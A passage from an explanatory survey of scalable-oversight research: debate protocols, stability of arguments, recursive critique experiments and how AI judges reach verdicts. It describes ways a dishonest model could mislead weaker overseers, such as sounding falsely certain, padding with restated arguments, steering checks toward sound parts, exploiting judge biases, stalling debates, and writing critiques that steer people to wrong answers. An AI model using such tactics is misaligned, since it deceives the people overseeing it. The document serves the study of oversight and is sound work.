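Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that some Bob can neutralise any strategy of Alice's while using only moderately more computation than she does. They start with an estimator that treats all outcomes as equally likely. If Alice could, on average, tell its estimates from the truth, they correct the estimates accordingly, and they repeat this until she no longer could. This takes a limited number of corrections, so the finished estimator is fairly small. But each correction requires knowing the true answers, so nobody could build a Bob this way, and they rely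 on training to find one.

Bob's computation also grows with 8 to the power of *q*. That factor is 64 for two sub-claims and about a billion for ten, so Alice can offer only a few sub-claims at a time. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so Alice may still benefit from lying on a particular one. The right strategy for Bob depends on what Alice does, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times in training for every update to Alice.

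### When small doubts add up

An honest Alice can count on her reward only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the sub-claims do not add up to a large doubt about the main claim. More precisely, a split of the main claim into sub-claims is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the main claim is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, however the errors coincide. The 2025 error was in an earlier version of this definition.

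Suppose Alice claims that most of the 90 studies of a drug show that it works, and 60 of them do. A majority is 46, so 15 of the 60 would have to be wrong to overturn the claim. In the worst case, errors always come in batches of exactly 15, and each study is in a quarter of the batches. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, a batch then occurs 4% of the time, so the split is stable with ρ = 4. If only 46 studies support the drug, one error is enough to overturn the claim. If each of those studies has a 1% chance of being wrong and no two are ever wrong at once, errors overturn the claim 46% of the time.

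| What the claim needs | ρ | Worst case if each sub-claim has a 1% chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| A majority of 90 studies, and 60 support it | 4 | 4% |
| A majority of 90 studies, and 46 support it | 46 | 46% |
| All 90 steps of a proof | 90 | 90% |

Instability hurts an honest Alice when, for example, she presents a correct proof with 90 steps and Bob wrongly says the conclusion is false. He can stay consistent by saying that exactly one step is wrong and giving each step a 1 in 90 chance of being that one. Whichever step Alice picks, Bob's estimate is off by only about one percentage point, so she gains almost nothing by exposing the error. If Alice instead had 60 supporting studies out of 90, Bob would have to put at least one of them 25 points too low, and she could pick that one. The stakes are multiplied by ρ in each round. Here ρ is four, which makes up for the error shrinking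 to a quarter.

Bob gives the correct proof the same numbers he would give an obfuscated proof with one hidden mistake, so both arguments fail. Buhl and colleagues describe the protocol as safe for all questions but useful only for the stable ones, since the others get no answer. The computation with 1,048,576 steps doesn't benefit either, because a claim that needs both of its halves has ρ = 2, which makes ρᵈ as large as *q*ᵈ.

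Barnes made this objection in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a plain-language account of the first version. Barnes was impressed by the theory but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, because it does not solve the examples from 2020. Barnes said the hard part had always been telling long correct arguments from obfuscated ones, since refusing both is an easy way to be safe. Irving agreed.

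How much the protocol leaves out therefore depends on how often Alice can find a stable argument. Brown-Cohen and Irving show that she can if there is enough independent evidence. If three independent pieces of evidence are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97% of the time. However, the judge has to know that the pieces are independent, and three articles that repeat the same faulty source are not. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open how often such evidence exists in practice and whether people can recognise it.

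The first attempt to train language models on the protocol did not get far enough to test any of this. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, used small Llama models (1 to 8 billion parameters) as prover and estimator on questions about long reading passages. They trained the estimator to match a larger model's verdicts on the sub-claims. In the run with the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate from a larger model, the sub-claims had little to do with the claims above them, and the estimates stayed near 50% at every level.

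Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and how models learn, and argue that the small scale was not the only cause. But they also list small models, shallow trees and noisy checks among the study's limits, and they did not test obfuscated arguments. Their prover never learned to split a claim sensibly, so the study hardly tested whether the incentives work.

### Checking at random, with the right odds

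In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li and colleagues cover the same class of questions with a simpler protocol. Alice splits the claim into sub-claims and commits to an answer for each. Bob works out how sensitive the main claim is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with odds he calculates, and Alice splits that one. This repeats until the last level, where a person checks the final answer, and Alice wins if it is right.

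To find the odds, Bob gives each sub-claim a weight, so that any set of errors large enough to overturn the main claim has a total weight of at least 1. He chooses the weights with the smallest sum that meets this condition. That sum is the sensitivity, and it equals the ρ in the definition of stability. With 60 supporting studies out of 90, Bob gives each of the 60 a weight of 1/15, so any 15 of them add up to 1 and all 60 add up to 4. If Alice is lying about the majority, at least 15 of the 60 are wrong, so a random pick has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a wrong one. Bob can do this without knowing which studies are flawed, as long as he understands how the claim depends on them.

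If Alice lies at the top level, the chance of catching her is at least 1/ρ in each round and 1/ρᵈ over the whole debate, where ρ is the sensitivity and d is the number of levels. With three levels, 90 sub-claims at each and a sensitivity of 4, the full tree has 90³ = 729,000 leaves, but a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie. The chance that a lie survives 300 debates is below 1%. If Alice is honest and knows all the answers, she wins every debate.

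This guarantee is stronger for the debaters than one that holds only on average. Alice's honest strategy wins on every question where she has a suitable argument, whatever Bob does. If she lies, Bob's strategy catches her with the stated probability, however she argues. Neither has to adapt to the other, which Li and colleagues expect to make training more stable.

They also prove that the protocol is instance-optimal, which means that no other method can greatly improve on it for any single question, easy or hard. In the three-level example, suppose every leaf asks a different question. Any method that is right 99% of the time, both when Alice's answer is true and when it is false, must then look up at least 63 human judgements, even if it can use the whole tree and help from an honest Bob. The protocol needs about 300, so a better one could reduce that number by a factor of five at most.

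The result also means that better rules cannot make the unstable arguments easy to check as long as human judgement is a black box, which one can question but not look inside. If a claim needs all 90 sub-claims at each of three levels, checking it takes about 729,000 judgements under any protocol of this kind. Chen and colleagues offer two kinds of single-model check. One requires a robust computation, which Li and colleagues show is a special case of low sensitivity. The other does not require robustness, but it assumes that the answers follow a low-degree polynomial, a simple kind of formula, so it does not treat their source as a black box.

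Li and colleagues think it implausible that we could open the black box, because that would require something like the source code of human judgement. They are a little more hopeful about protocols that use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, because picking at random doesn't use whatever he knows about where the error might be.

Li and colleagues still assume that Alice can answer every sub-claim she offers and that a person's answer at a leaf is correct by definition. The second assumption matters more when the debate has to run hundreds of times. In 300 debates, a judge who errs on 1% of leaves would fail an honest Alice about three times and might fail a careful liar only five times.

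### Knowledge that came without an argument

All these protocols need an argument they can split into parts, but people and models know many things without having an argument for them. Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge worked out step by step from knowledge learned by seeing many examples. An experienced physicist may be right to be 90% sure of an answer but unable to write an argument whose every step a layperson could check. Barnes describes someone who has done many problems and feels that one approach will get messy and another will not. Buhl and colleagues expect the same difficulty in AI research, where "research taste", a sense of which experiments are worth running, may be hard to defend with a deductive argument. Spelling out such knowledge might also take an enormous argument tree.

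Bob can use some of this knowledge in prover-estimator debate because he only has to give a number, without explaining it. Irving adds that the debaters should be the same model or similar ones, so that Bob can draw on the same intuitions as Alice. Irving does not expect the guarantee to hold if Alice is much stronger. The protocol helps an honest Alice less, because she still has to turn her intuition into sub-claims that she can answer and a person can eventually check.

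Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that the questions people care about fall into two groups. Some, such as those in mathematics, depend on every step being correct, and debaters could answer them with proofs in Lean, which a computer checks. Others, including many in empirical science, rest on many uncertain observations and may have stable arguments. Nobody has shown that this division works, and judgements of research taste don't clearly belong to either group.

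In 2020, Barnes and Christiano looked beyond debate to methods that would let people trust as a whole what a model has learned from its data, without verifying each answer. Barnes still hopes for a protocol that could show whether the debaters would notice a flaw if there were one. Mathematicians' failure to object to a long proof is some evidence for it, because they can often see quickly whether a proposed lemma is sound, but a lack of objections is no evidence about whether a range of numbers contains a factor of RSA-2048, because nobody can see that quickly.

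Pfau, who co-wrote the safety case, has suggested a way to study the problem. The debaters can see a textbook's proof of a theorem, but the judge can't, and they debate whether the proof uses a certain other theorem. A dishonest debater can offer a different valid proof, so checking each step doesn't show which proof is the textbook's. The judge has to decide which proof a textbook would naturally give, and Pfau does not know what independent evidence for that would look like.

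## Is a critique of a critique easier to check than the answer?

Recursive justification can also work by criticism, as when Alice objected to a trip to Bali and Bob answered her objection. The judge then assesses whichever level of criticism is easiest to judge. This helps only if the higher levels are easier to judge than the lower ones.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* that a critique of a critique should be easier to check than the answer. RLHF relies on the assumption that judging an answer is easier than producing one. Since a critique is also something produced, judging one should be easier than writing one, and the same should hold at each further level. For example, a complex proof is hard to review directly, but a critique of it has already picked out the key steps. Managers similarly review their subordinates'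 assessments instead of going through all the details.

The proof example works best when the critique identifies a specific error, such as a division by zero on line 40, because the reader can then check that line. If the critic claims that the proof is correct, the reader has no particular line to check, and confirming the critique may take as much work as checking the proof. A further critique that agrees doesn't reduce this work, since a whole series of critiques could miss a well-hidden flaw.

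### Critiques as an aid to human checkers

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022), from OpenAI, tested a single level of criticism by giving model-written critiques to people looking for flaws in a model's answers. The critiques helped people find more flaws without spending much longer, and people edited only 15.3% of the model critiques they used. Most of the extra flaws were minor, and more were omissions than errors. People also rated the answers lower, but this doesn't show that their ratings became more accurate. OpenAI's summary, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), adds that larger models were better at criticising their own output, and that size improved their critiques more than their summaries.

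In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and then rank critiques of the altered programs. Ranking them is hard because one critique may correctly describe a serious bug but also include a false claim, while another contains two accurate but trivial complaints. The contractors therefore also recorded whether each critique was comprehensive and whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks.

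Critiques can contain invented bugs, so they need checking too. *The Critique of Critique* (2024) automates this by breaking a critique into small units of information and assessing those. It reports that open-source critics often got facts wrong. *RealCritic* (2025) instead judges a critique by whether it leads to a better solution, since a critic can correctly call a solution wrong and still misunderstand the error.

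### One exam question at three levels

Wen and colleagues start with a *response*, which is someone's reasoning and answer. A *critique* compares two responses to the same question. A *critique of critique*, or C², compares two critiques, and its writer can also see the two responses. A third-order critique, C³, compares two C² critiques, and so on.

One example, from a Chinese reading test, asks which of four options does not reflect the value of traditional crafts described in a passage. The first response picks the option about ploughs and hoes because it is about using tools. The second picks the option about medical pottery because the passage mentions kitchen pottery but not medical pottery.

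Two critics then read both responses and side with the second. One notices that, in the sentence quoted in the first response, ploughs and hoes bear the marks of handicraft, which counts against picking them. At the next level, an annotator confirms the mismatch between kitchen and medical pottery. The annotator also complains that one critic moved too quickly from "handicraft marks" to "traditional crafts", but this doesn't affect the answer.

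Every level ends with an answer to the original question. The experiments therefore measure how often people answer it correctly after reading everything from the levels below, not how often they assess a critique correctly. Both critics had already chosen the right option before the last annotator answered, so the annotator could have been right just by agreeing with them.

### People checking people

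In the first experiment, people did the work at every level. Wen and colleagues recruited 32 participants with bachelor's degrees, most of whom had worked full-time as data annotators. The questions came from Chinese exams. They covered English and Chinese reading and school mathematics from the university entrance exam (Gaokao), plus one mixed set and one set of visual puzzles from the civil service exam. Each set had 64 multiple-choice questions, so each question counts for 1.6 percentage points. Participants had up to 20 minutes per question at each level.

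Higher levels of critique might do better only because more people have worked on the question. One C² takes five pieces of work: two responses, two critiques and the C² itself. Wen and colleagues therefore compare it with a majority vote among five responses, and with a vote among three critiques of the same two responses, which also takes five pieces of work.

| Accuracy (%) | One response | Vote of five responses | One critique | Vote of three critiques | C² |
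|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading (CET-6) | 49.1 | 55.8 | 58.1 | 60.8 | 60.9 |
| Gaokao mathematics | 66.3 | 81.8 | 82.5 | 86.6 | 90.6 |
| Gaokao Chinese | 71.6 | 79.7 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0 | 78.1 | 75.0 | 77.1 | 79.7 |
| Civil service exam | 69.7 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 84.9 | 85.9 |

C² beat a single response by 12 to 24 points, but much of that gain came from having more opinions. A vote of five responses accounted for about 16 of the 24 points in mathematics and 13 of the 15 on the visual puzzles. Comparing C² with a vote of three critiques is a harder test, because it shows whether going up a level is better than collecting more critiques at the same level. C² never did worse than that vote, but its advantage ranged from zero to four points and averaged about one question in 64, so the evidence leans only slightly towards recursion.

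Wen and colleagues also compare C² with a "naive" vote that pools the two responses and the two critiques. C² is more accurate on all five sets, by three to nine points, which they take as evidence that the annotators added insight of their own. But the pooled vote is an easy baseline to beat. It gives the original responses as much weight as the critiques, and on every set it was less accurate than a single critique.

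They tested another level, C³, on two of the sets. It reached 67.2% in English, about four points above a vote of three C² judgements, and 93.8% in mathematics, about three points above. Each difference amounts to fewer than three questions.

People usually became faster and more confident as they moved from responses to critiques of critiques (C²). The average time per question fell from 17.8 minutes to 10.3 in Chinese reading, though in mathematics it rose from 14.6 to 15.5. Average confidence in mathematics rose from 3.2 to 4.0 on a five-point scale. These times cover only the last step. Producing one C² in mathematics took about 74 minutes in total, but if a model did the earlier steps, a supervisor would need to work for only the last 15 minutes or so.

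Speed and confidence are weak evidence that judging well has become easier, because people may just be agreeing with what they read. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a trial in which four people rated a conference paper based on one AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the conference's original ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. The trial covered only one paper, but the result fits the worry that a detailed critique pulls readers towards the same view by determining which issues they consider.

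### People checking models

For the second experiment, Wen and colleagues chose harder questions, on which the models did better than the annotators. These were the last two multiple-choice problems of Gaokao mathematics papers and reading questions from TEM4, an exam for English majors. Two versions of the language model Qwen2.5, with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, wrote the responses and the critiques, and the same annotators judged them.

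The study's most encouraging result was in mathematics, where annotators who did worse than the models on their own outperformed them after reading the models' work. Alone, the annotators got 43.75% of the questions right and the smaller model got 46.09%. The annotators reached 53.12% after reading two of the smaller model's responses, and 56.25% when they also read two of its critiques. The larger model scored 63.28%, while the annotators reached 68.75% with its responses and 70.31% with its critiques as well.

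Most of the improvement came at the first step. Adding the model's critiques gained two more questions with the smaller model and one with the larger. The critiques mattered more in English. There, the annotators alone got 34.38% right and the smaller model alone got 52.34%. The annotators reached 59.38% when they had the model's responses and 67.19% when they also had its critiques. However, the model reached 61.72% with its own critiques and no human help, slightly better than the annotators did with only its responses.

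Accuracy fell at the next level of critique, from C² to C³, in mathematics with both models (to 54.69% and 65.62%) and in English with the smaller model (to 64.06%). These drops amount to one to three questions and could be chance, but they don't support the idea that the task keeps getting easier. In English, confidence rose very slightly while accuracy fell. In mathematics, the time per question dropped from 23.9 minutes at C² to 16.6 at C³ with the smaller model, but rose with the larger one.

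Wen and colleagues report no majority vote for this experiment, so part of the gain may again come from seeing two attempts instead of one. A second attempt is especially useful on multiple-choice questions, because two responses that disagree narrow four options to two plausible ones, each with an argument attached. Two attempts at a long report or a large program don't narrow the possibilities this way. The models are also far weaker than those of late 2026, and nobody had trained them to convince the annotators of wrong answers.

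### Models checking models

When models did all the answering and criticising, the levels above the first critique added little. Wen and colleagues prompted Gemma2 9B and Qwen2.5 14B to answer questions and criticise their own answers, using questions each model got right sometimes but less than 70% of the time. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, one model's accuracy rose from 22.3% to 33.0% with the first critique, then fell to 31.8% by C³. The other's rose from 34.7% to 36.8% over all three levels. Wen and colleagues suspect that models tend to add up the earlier judgements instead of finding the decisive error, perhaps because their training data contains few critiques.

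Other tests from the time gave similar results. According to The Decoder's *Most AI models fail at self-criticism, but OpenAI's o1-mini keeps getting better*, most models in the *RealCritic* tests did worse after trying to correct their own mistakes. The exception was o1-mini, an early reasoning model, which usually improved. Training can also produce better critics. In *Critique-RL*, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter critic with reinforcement learning and reported gains of 9.02% on the kinds of task used in training and 5.70% on others.

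A revised version of Wen and colleagues' paper tests recursion as a source of training signals, and varies which model is stronger. A model answers mathematics problems and criticises its own answers, and a separate critic of a different size gives the final critique. Those final critiques train a reward model, which then chooses among several new answers to each problem. The score is the share of problems for which it picks a correct answer, divided by the share for which at least one answer is correct. If at least one answer is correct for 80% of all problems and the reward model picks a correct one for 60% of all problems, the score is 0.75.

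When a 7-billion-parameter critic supervised a larger model, higher-order critiques generally gave better scores than direct ones. When the critic was the stronger model, direct critique worked better, probably because the weaker model's comments on itself were misleading. This pattern suits human oversight, where people will be the weaker party. But it depends on the larger model criticising itself honestly, as it did here.

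A single critique from a weaker model can also help a stronger one. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a model that scored 40% on problems from AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, criticised the work of one that scored 71.67%. The stronger model then revised its answers and scored 75%, a gain of two problems out of the 60 from the two years tested. The stronger model decides which criticisms to accept in this setup, whereas in oversight the weaker party makes the final decision.

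All of these mathematics tests have reference answers. When a task has none, another model has to decide whether a critique helped, and its verdict may not be reliable. *RAudit* (2026) used two judges, GPT-4o and the stronger GPT-5.2, to assess the same 1,000 cases in which models revised their answers after criticism. The researchers sorted five models by how they responded to criticism, and three of them fell into a different category when the judge changed. Whether criticism seemed to do more good than harm also depended heavily on the judge.

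### Nobody is paid to object

Unlike debate, recursive self-critiquing doesn't reward anyone for exposing an error. Wen and colleagues note this difference and rely instead on higher-level critiques being easier to check.

Critique without an opponent has some advantages over debate with assigned positions. No model has to defend an answer it would otherwise judge false, and a critic can agree with both responses or reject both and propose a third answer.

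However, the model under supervision writes both the answers and the critiques, so any misconception it has will probably recur at every level. A person who reads two critiques that agree may then mistake the agreement for independent confirmation. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of models that assess other models' judgements, concludes that stacking such layers has limited value because the models have similar biases and mostly check consistency instead of truth. In the peer-review trial, the AI gave its own critique an 8 and flagged no problems in it, but it raised several flags about the critiques written by people.

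A model could even write critiques designed to steer people towards a wrong answer. The obvious remedy is to have a separate model write the critiques and reward it for finding real mistakes. That would turn the method into a form of proposer-critic debate, in which the first critique seems to provide most of the benefit.

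## How does the judge reach a verdict?

The same debate can end differently depending on how the judge turns the arguments into a decision. We can compare judging procedures using a conference timetable adapted from *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. A speaker called Lee gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sits on a panel from 10:15 to 10:45.

Two debaters can see a photograph of a conference timetable, but the judge cannot. The judge must decide whether Lee is scheduled for two sessions at once. Alice says no, because Lee's keynote ends at 10:30 and the panel starts at 10:45. She adds that the organisers have run the conference for years. Bob correctly says that the panel starts at 10:15, and that Alice has mistaken its finishing time for its starting time.

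### A choice, a probability or an average

In a forced choice, the judge names one answer. A judge who is 51% sure that Bob is right gives the same verdict as one who is 99% sure, so Alice can win by pushing the judge's confidence in Bob just below 50%. The order of the arguments might be enough to do that. In *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)*, Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi (2026) showed a single GPT-4-Turbo judge each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped the second time. The judge gave the same verdict only 81.7% of the time.

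The judge can also choose at once or reason first. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had 16 small models judge whether another model's answer was correct, and tested 13 of them both ways. Eight of the 13 did better on mathematics when they gave a verdict within ten tokens (words or parts of words), while eight of the 13 did better on general reasoning when they reasoned first. Reasoning first raised one model's accuracy from 71% to 95% on a test of what pronouns refer to. These judges were given the correct answer, so they had much less to work out than the judge of a debate.

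Reasoning can also make a judge easier to influence. Laddha and colleagues told their judges to adopt different attitudes, such as strictness or leniency. Phi-4-mini, a small model, varied in accuracy by about one point across these attitudes when it answered immediately, and by almost 12 when it reasoned first. The accuracy of the strongest judges barely changed. Alice can't rewrite a judge's instructions, but she could ask the judge to give her the benefit of the doubt.

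A judge who states a probability gives more information than one who must pick a side. If the judge says there is a 70% chance of a clash, a developer can send the question to a person. Under a suitable scoring rule, the judge expects the best score when it reports its belief honestly. With the logarithmic rule that Michael and colleagues used with human judges, someone who believes 70% expects a score of about −0.88 for saying so and about −2.0 for claiming 99%. The rule can't correct a mistaken belief, and a dishonest debater would try to create one by sounding certain, since a judge may take confidence for evidence.

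Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same judge may give different verdicts on the same debate. Using the average or majority verdict from several runs reduces this noise. If the judge sides with Bob in 60% of runs, a majority of five runs sides with him 68% of the time, but this falls to 32% if the judge sides with him in only 40% of runs. Repetition strengthens whatever leaning the judge already has, so it helps Alice if she has found a bias that makes the judge favor her.

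### Scoring the premises

Instead of reacting to a whole speech, the judge can assess the statements in it one at a time. Adhikari and Lapata (2025), in *Debating for Better Reasoning*, wrote a rubric of this kind for a blind judge, a text-only model that rules on a dispute about an image it cannot see. Each debater first supplies a general description of the image. After the debate, the judge lists every premise and rates it from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on three qualities:

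- **Relevance:** does the premise count for or against the answer?
- **Acceptability:** is it believable by common sense, and consistent with the debater's other premises?
- **Credibility:** does it give enough detail, and does it seem to come from the image instead of from the written description?

The judge keeps only the premises whose three scores are all 3, and checks them against the same debater's description. A premise may add to the description but must not contradict it. The judge then decides which answer the remaining premises support.

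Suppose Alice's description mentions in passing that the panel runs from 10:15 to 10:45. A judge might rate the debate like this:

| Premise | Relevance | Acceptability | Credibility | Fits own description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice: the panel starts at 10:45 | 3 | 3 | 3 | No |
| Alice: the organisers are experienced | 1 | 3 | 1 | Not checked |
| Bob: the panel starts at 10:15 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
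| Bob: Alice misread the finishing time | 3 | 3 | 2 | Not checked |

The two starting times are tied on ratings alone, so the judge decides between them by comparing them with Alice's description. This works because Alice wrote the description before she knew which detail would matter. If she had left out the times, or invented a false one and repeated it in the debate, her premise would have passed. Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge that an eloquent model with a made-up description can mislead the judge. The credibility rating could make this worse, since invented details raise a premise's rating as much as real ones do.

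The consistency rule can remove bad evidence from both sides. In one debate that Adhikari and Lapata print, two models argue over which of two American states has more hospital beds per person, according to a shaded map. In the second round, each model reverses its first-round claim about which state is darker. A judge applying the rubric strictly would have to mark down those claims on both sides, leaving almost nothing to decide on.

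However, nothing forces the judge to apply the rubric strictly. In a sample judgement about grey cars and minivans, the judge gives one debater's premises only a 2 for acceptability, then says they scored high on every aspect and rules for that debater. Software could easily enforce the filter, but the model would still produce the ratings.

### Computing the verdict from a graph

Software can also calculate the verdict from the ratings. *ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) turns a discussion among several models into a graph. Each argument is a node, and a coordinating model assigns it a base score *w* between 0 and 1. Each link runs from an argument to the one it supports or attacks. The links form a tree, with a proposed answer at the top and replies to replies further down.

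The calculation starts at the bottom. An argument that nobody has replied to keeps its base score as its final strength. For any other argument, let *A* be the product of (1 − *s*) over its attackers, where *s* is each attacker's final strength, and let *S* be the same product over its supporters. If there are no attackers, *A* is 1, and likewise for *S*. In the simplest version of the rule that Jin and colleagues use by default, the final strength is:

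- *w* + (1 − *w*)(*A* − *S*) if *A* is at least as large as *S*
- *w* − *w*(*S* − *A*) if *A* is smaller

Strong supporters make *S* small, which moves the strength towards 1, and strong attackers make *A* small, which moves it towards 0.

For example, the answer "there is a clash" has a base score of 0.5. Bob's premise that the panel starts at 10:15 supports it, with a score of 0.8. Alice's premise that the panel starts at 10:45 attacks it, with a score of 0.6. Bob's remark that Alice misread the finishing time attacks her premise, with a score of 0.5.

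Alice's premise has one attacker and no supporters, so *A* is 0.5 and *S* is 1. The premise's strength falls from 0.6 to 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. For the main answer, *A* is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and *S* is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The opposite answer, "there is no clash", has its own tree with the supporting and attacking roles swapped. It ends at 0.25, below the main answer's 0.75, so Bob wins.

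Anyone can rerun this calculation with one link removed to see how much an argument mattered. Without Bob's remark about the misreading, the answer's strength would be 0.60 instead of 0.75, so the remark added 0.15. A judge's written explanation can't be tested this way, because it may not describe how the judge actually decided.

A debater can exploit the formula by adding arguments. If Alice restates her point in two more wordings that each score 0.6, and Bob answers neither, "there is a clash" falls to about 0.46 and "there is no clash" rises to about 0.54, so she wins without saying anything new. Jin and colleagues therefore have the program compare the texts and discard arguments that are too similar to ones already in the graph. Alice can still benefit from offering several different bad reasons if the coordinating model scores each one reasonably well, because the formula relies on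 that model's impressions.

The system can also overrule the graph. The coordinating model reads the main arguments and a compressed transcript, without seeing any scores, and gives its own verdict. If it disagrees with the graph and is confident enough, the program looks for a single link whose removal would make the graph's verdict match. A debater who does not win on the graph might therefore still win simply by being persuasive. Under the default rule, this step changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point on any of the seven test sets.

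With GPT-4o-mini in every role, ARGORA beat a majority vote of three similarly prompted answers by almost six points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It did about one point worse than the vote on difficult science questions. The discussion may therefore help the model avoid some mistakes. But no participant was weaker than the others, so the results don't show how well a weak judge would assign the base scores.

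### Enough passed checks

All these procedures depend on how convincing the judge finds an argument. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* instead proposes that a human judge should accept a model's claim only after it has passed enough checks, each with a known chance of exposing an error. The judge keeps an evidence value that starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies it by 1/*q*, where *q* is the highest probability that a false claim could pass that check, allowing for mistakes by the judge. The judge rejects the claim if it fails any check, and accepts it when the value reaches 1/δ, where δ is the tolerated probability of accepting a false claim. For a 5% risk, the value must reach 20.

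The error bound works like a bet. Suppose the claim is false and *q* is 0.9. With each check, the judge's stake has at most a 90% chance of being multiplied by 1/0.9, and otherwise it drops to zero, so on average it doesn't grow. If the stake starts at 1, it therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. This holds however the model adapts its answers, and the judge doesn't have to decide in advance how many checks to make.

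For the timetable, the judge first needs access to the original records. Suppose "no clash" means meeting ten requirements, one of which is that Lee's two sessions don't overlap. If the judge picks a requirement at random each time and never makes a mistake, *q* is 0.9 and the answer must pass 29 checks to be accepted. Going through the whole list would take only ten checks. The paper's own example has 100 requirements and a judge who gets each check right 90% of the time. The answer must then pass 332 checks, while checking every requirement twice would take 200 and miss a clash at most 1% of the time.

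Random checks are more useful when each one tests the whole claim. To verify the product of two large matrices (grids of numbers), the judge can multiply both sides of the claimed equation by a random list of zeros and ones and compare the results. A wrong product fails each check at least half the time, so five passes raise the evidence value to 32, however large the matrices are.

More checks also give the judge more chances to reject a correct claim by mistake. If a single mistake were enough to reject a claim, a judge who is right on 90% of checks would reject about 41% of correct claims in reviews with five checks.

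An honest opponent can spare the judge most of this work by naming the requirement that fails, as with the misplaced comma in the contract. But if Bob is dishonest, he might name a requirement that holds, and the judge would learn very little about the others by checking it.

A dishonest model could exploit the procedure by steering the judge's questions towards sound parts of the claim. To counter this, the paper proposes reserving a fixed share of the rounds for random checks, but if that share is a third, acceptance takes about three times as many passes. The model could also answer truthfully but arrange the records to make the judge more likely to misread them. The guarantee covers this only if the assumed rate of slips already accounts for the extra misreadings, and nobody has yet measured that rate with people.

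The paper's simulations use a looser procedure, in which a weaker model challenges a stronger one and decides when to accept its answer, without using a threshold. When Claude Haiku 4.5 checked Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to graduate-level science questions, it accepted 67% of correct first answers unchanged and 15% of wrong ones. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of correct answers and 32% of wrong ones, so its acceptance was evidence of a correct answer only on the science questions.

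### When to stop listening

In D3, two sets of models argue for two competing answers, a judge scores their arguments and a jury votes. In the version with several rounds, the judge gives each side a score and written feedback after every round. The program stops the debate when the gap between the scores settles, when the debate uses up its token budget, or after five rounds, whichever comes first.

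If the judge gave Bob 70 and Alice 60 after the first round, then Bob 80 and Alice 50 after both the second and third, the gap would grow from 10 to 30 and stay there, so the debate would end. Harrasse and colleagues report that 58% of debates stopped by the second round and that debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average. Continuing past that point changed the verdict in only 6% of cases, mostly near-ties.

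Those figures come from comparisons of chatbot answers, where the better answer is the one people prefer. A debate over a hidden error may need longer, because the scores can stay level for two rounds while the honest debater is still working towards the error. A dishonest debater who is ahead would therefore try to keep the scores as they are, for example by repeating the same points. Irving and colleagues' rule, that a debate ends only when one side resigns, doesn't have this weakness, but a stubborn debater could use it to drag out the debate. Debaters could also exploit the judge's feedback, because they learn from it each round what this judge rewards.

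Harrasse and colleagues also tested a single-round version in which three advocates argue for each answer. It agreed with human preferences 85.1% of the time on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations. The longer version agreed 86.3% of the time but used about 50% more tokens. The researchers argue mathematically that taking the best of several defences widens the gap between a good answer and a bad one, assuming the judge already tends to score defences of the better answer higher. But if the judge has a weakness, three advocates for the wrong answer are more likely to find it than one would be.

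### Narrowing the disagreement first

A mediator would handle the timetable differently, by first asking Alice and Bob what they agree on. Both accept that Lee is on the panel and that the keynote ends at 10:30. They differ only on when the panel starts, so the judge can ignore everything else, including the organisers' experience. A judge who can look up one fact therefore knows to check the start time, but a judge who can't look anything up still has to decide whom to believe.

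There is some theoretical reason to have debaters cooperate rather than compete. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, point out that competing debaters can end up saying nothing informative because the judge ignores them, which in turn makes the judge right to ignore them. In that worst case, the judge does no better than without the debate. In their alternative, the instructions tell debaters to supply missing evidence, concede the opponent's correct points and look for weaknesses in their own case, while software checks the debaters' quotations.

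They tested this on finding errors in GPT-4's answers, using six pairs of models. They measured performance with F2, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that are real, giving more weight to the first. For four of the six pairs, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points below the better model working alone, and its debaters often misstated the task's requirements or made overconfident claims. Cooperative debate was the only kind that, on average, beat the better model working alone.

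This is evidence that the instructions matter, but weaker evidence about oversight. In the comparisons that Chen, Niu and colleagues describe in detail, one of the debating models also served as the judge, so the judge was not a weaker party. Their proof that cooperation is at least as good compares the worst outcome of competition with the best outcome of cooperation. It also assumes that the cooperative debaters want to inform the judge, which an instruction can't guarantee. A dishonest Alice would agree with Bob about the keynote, appear reasonable and hold firm on the one time that matters. She could also try to define the disagreement so that it leaves out the flaw.

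### When more judges help

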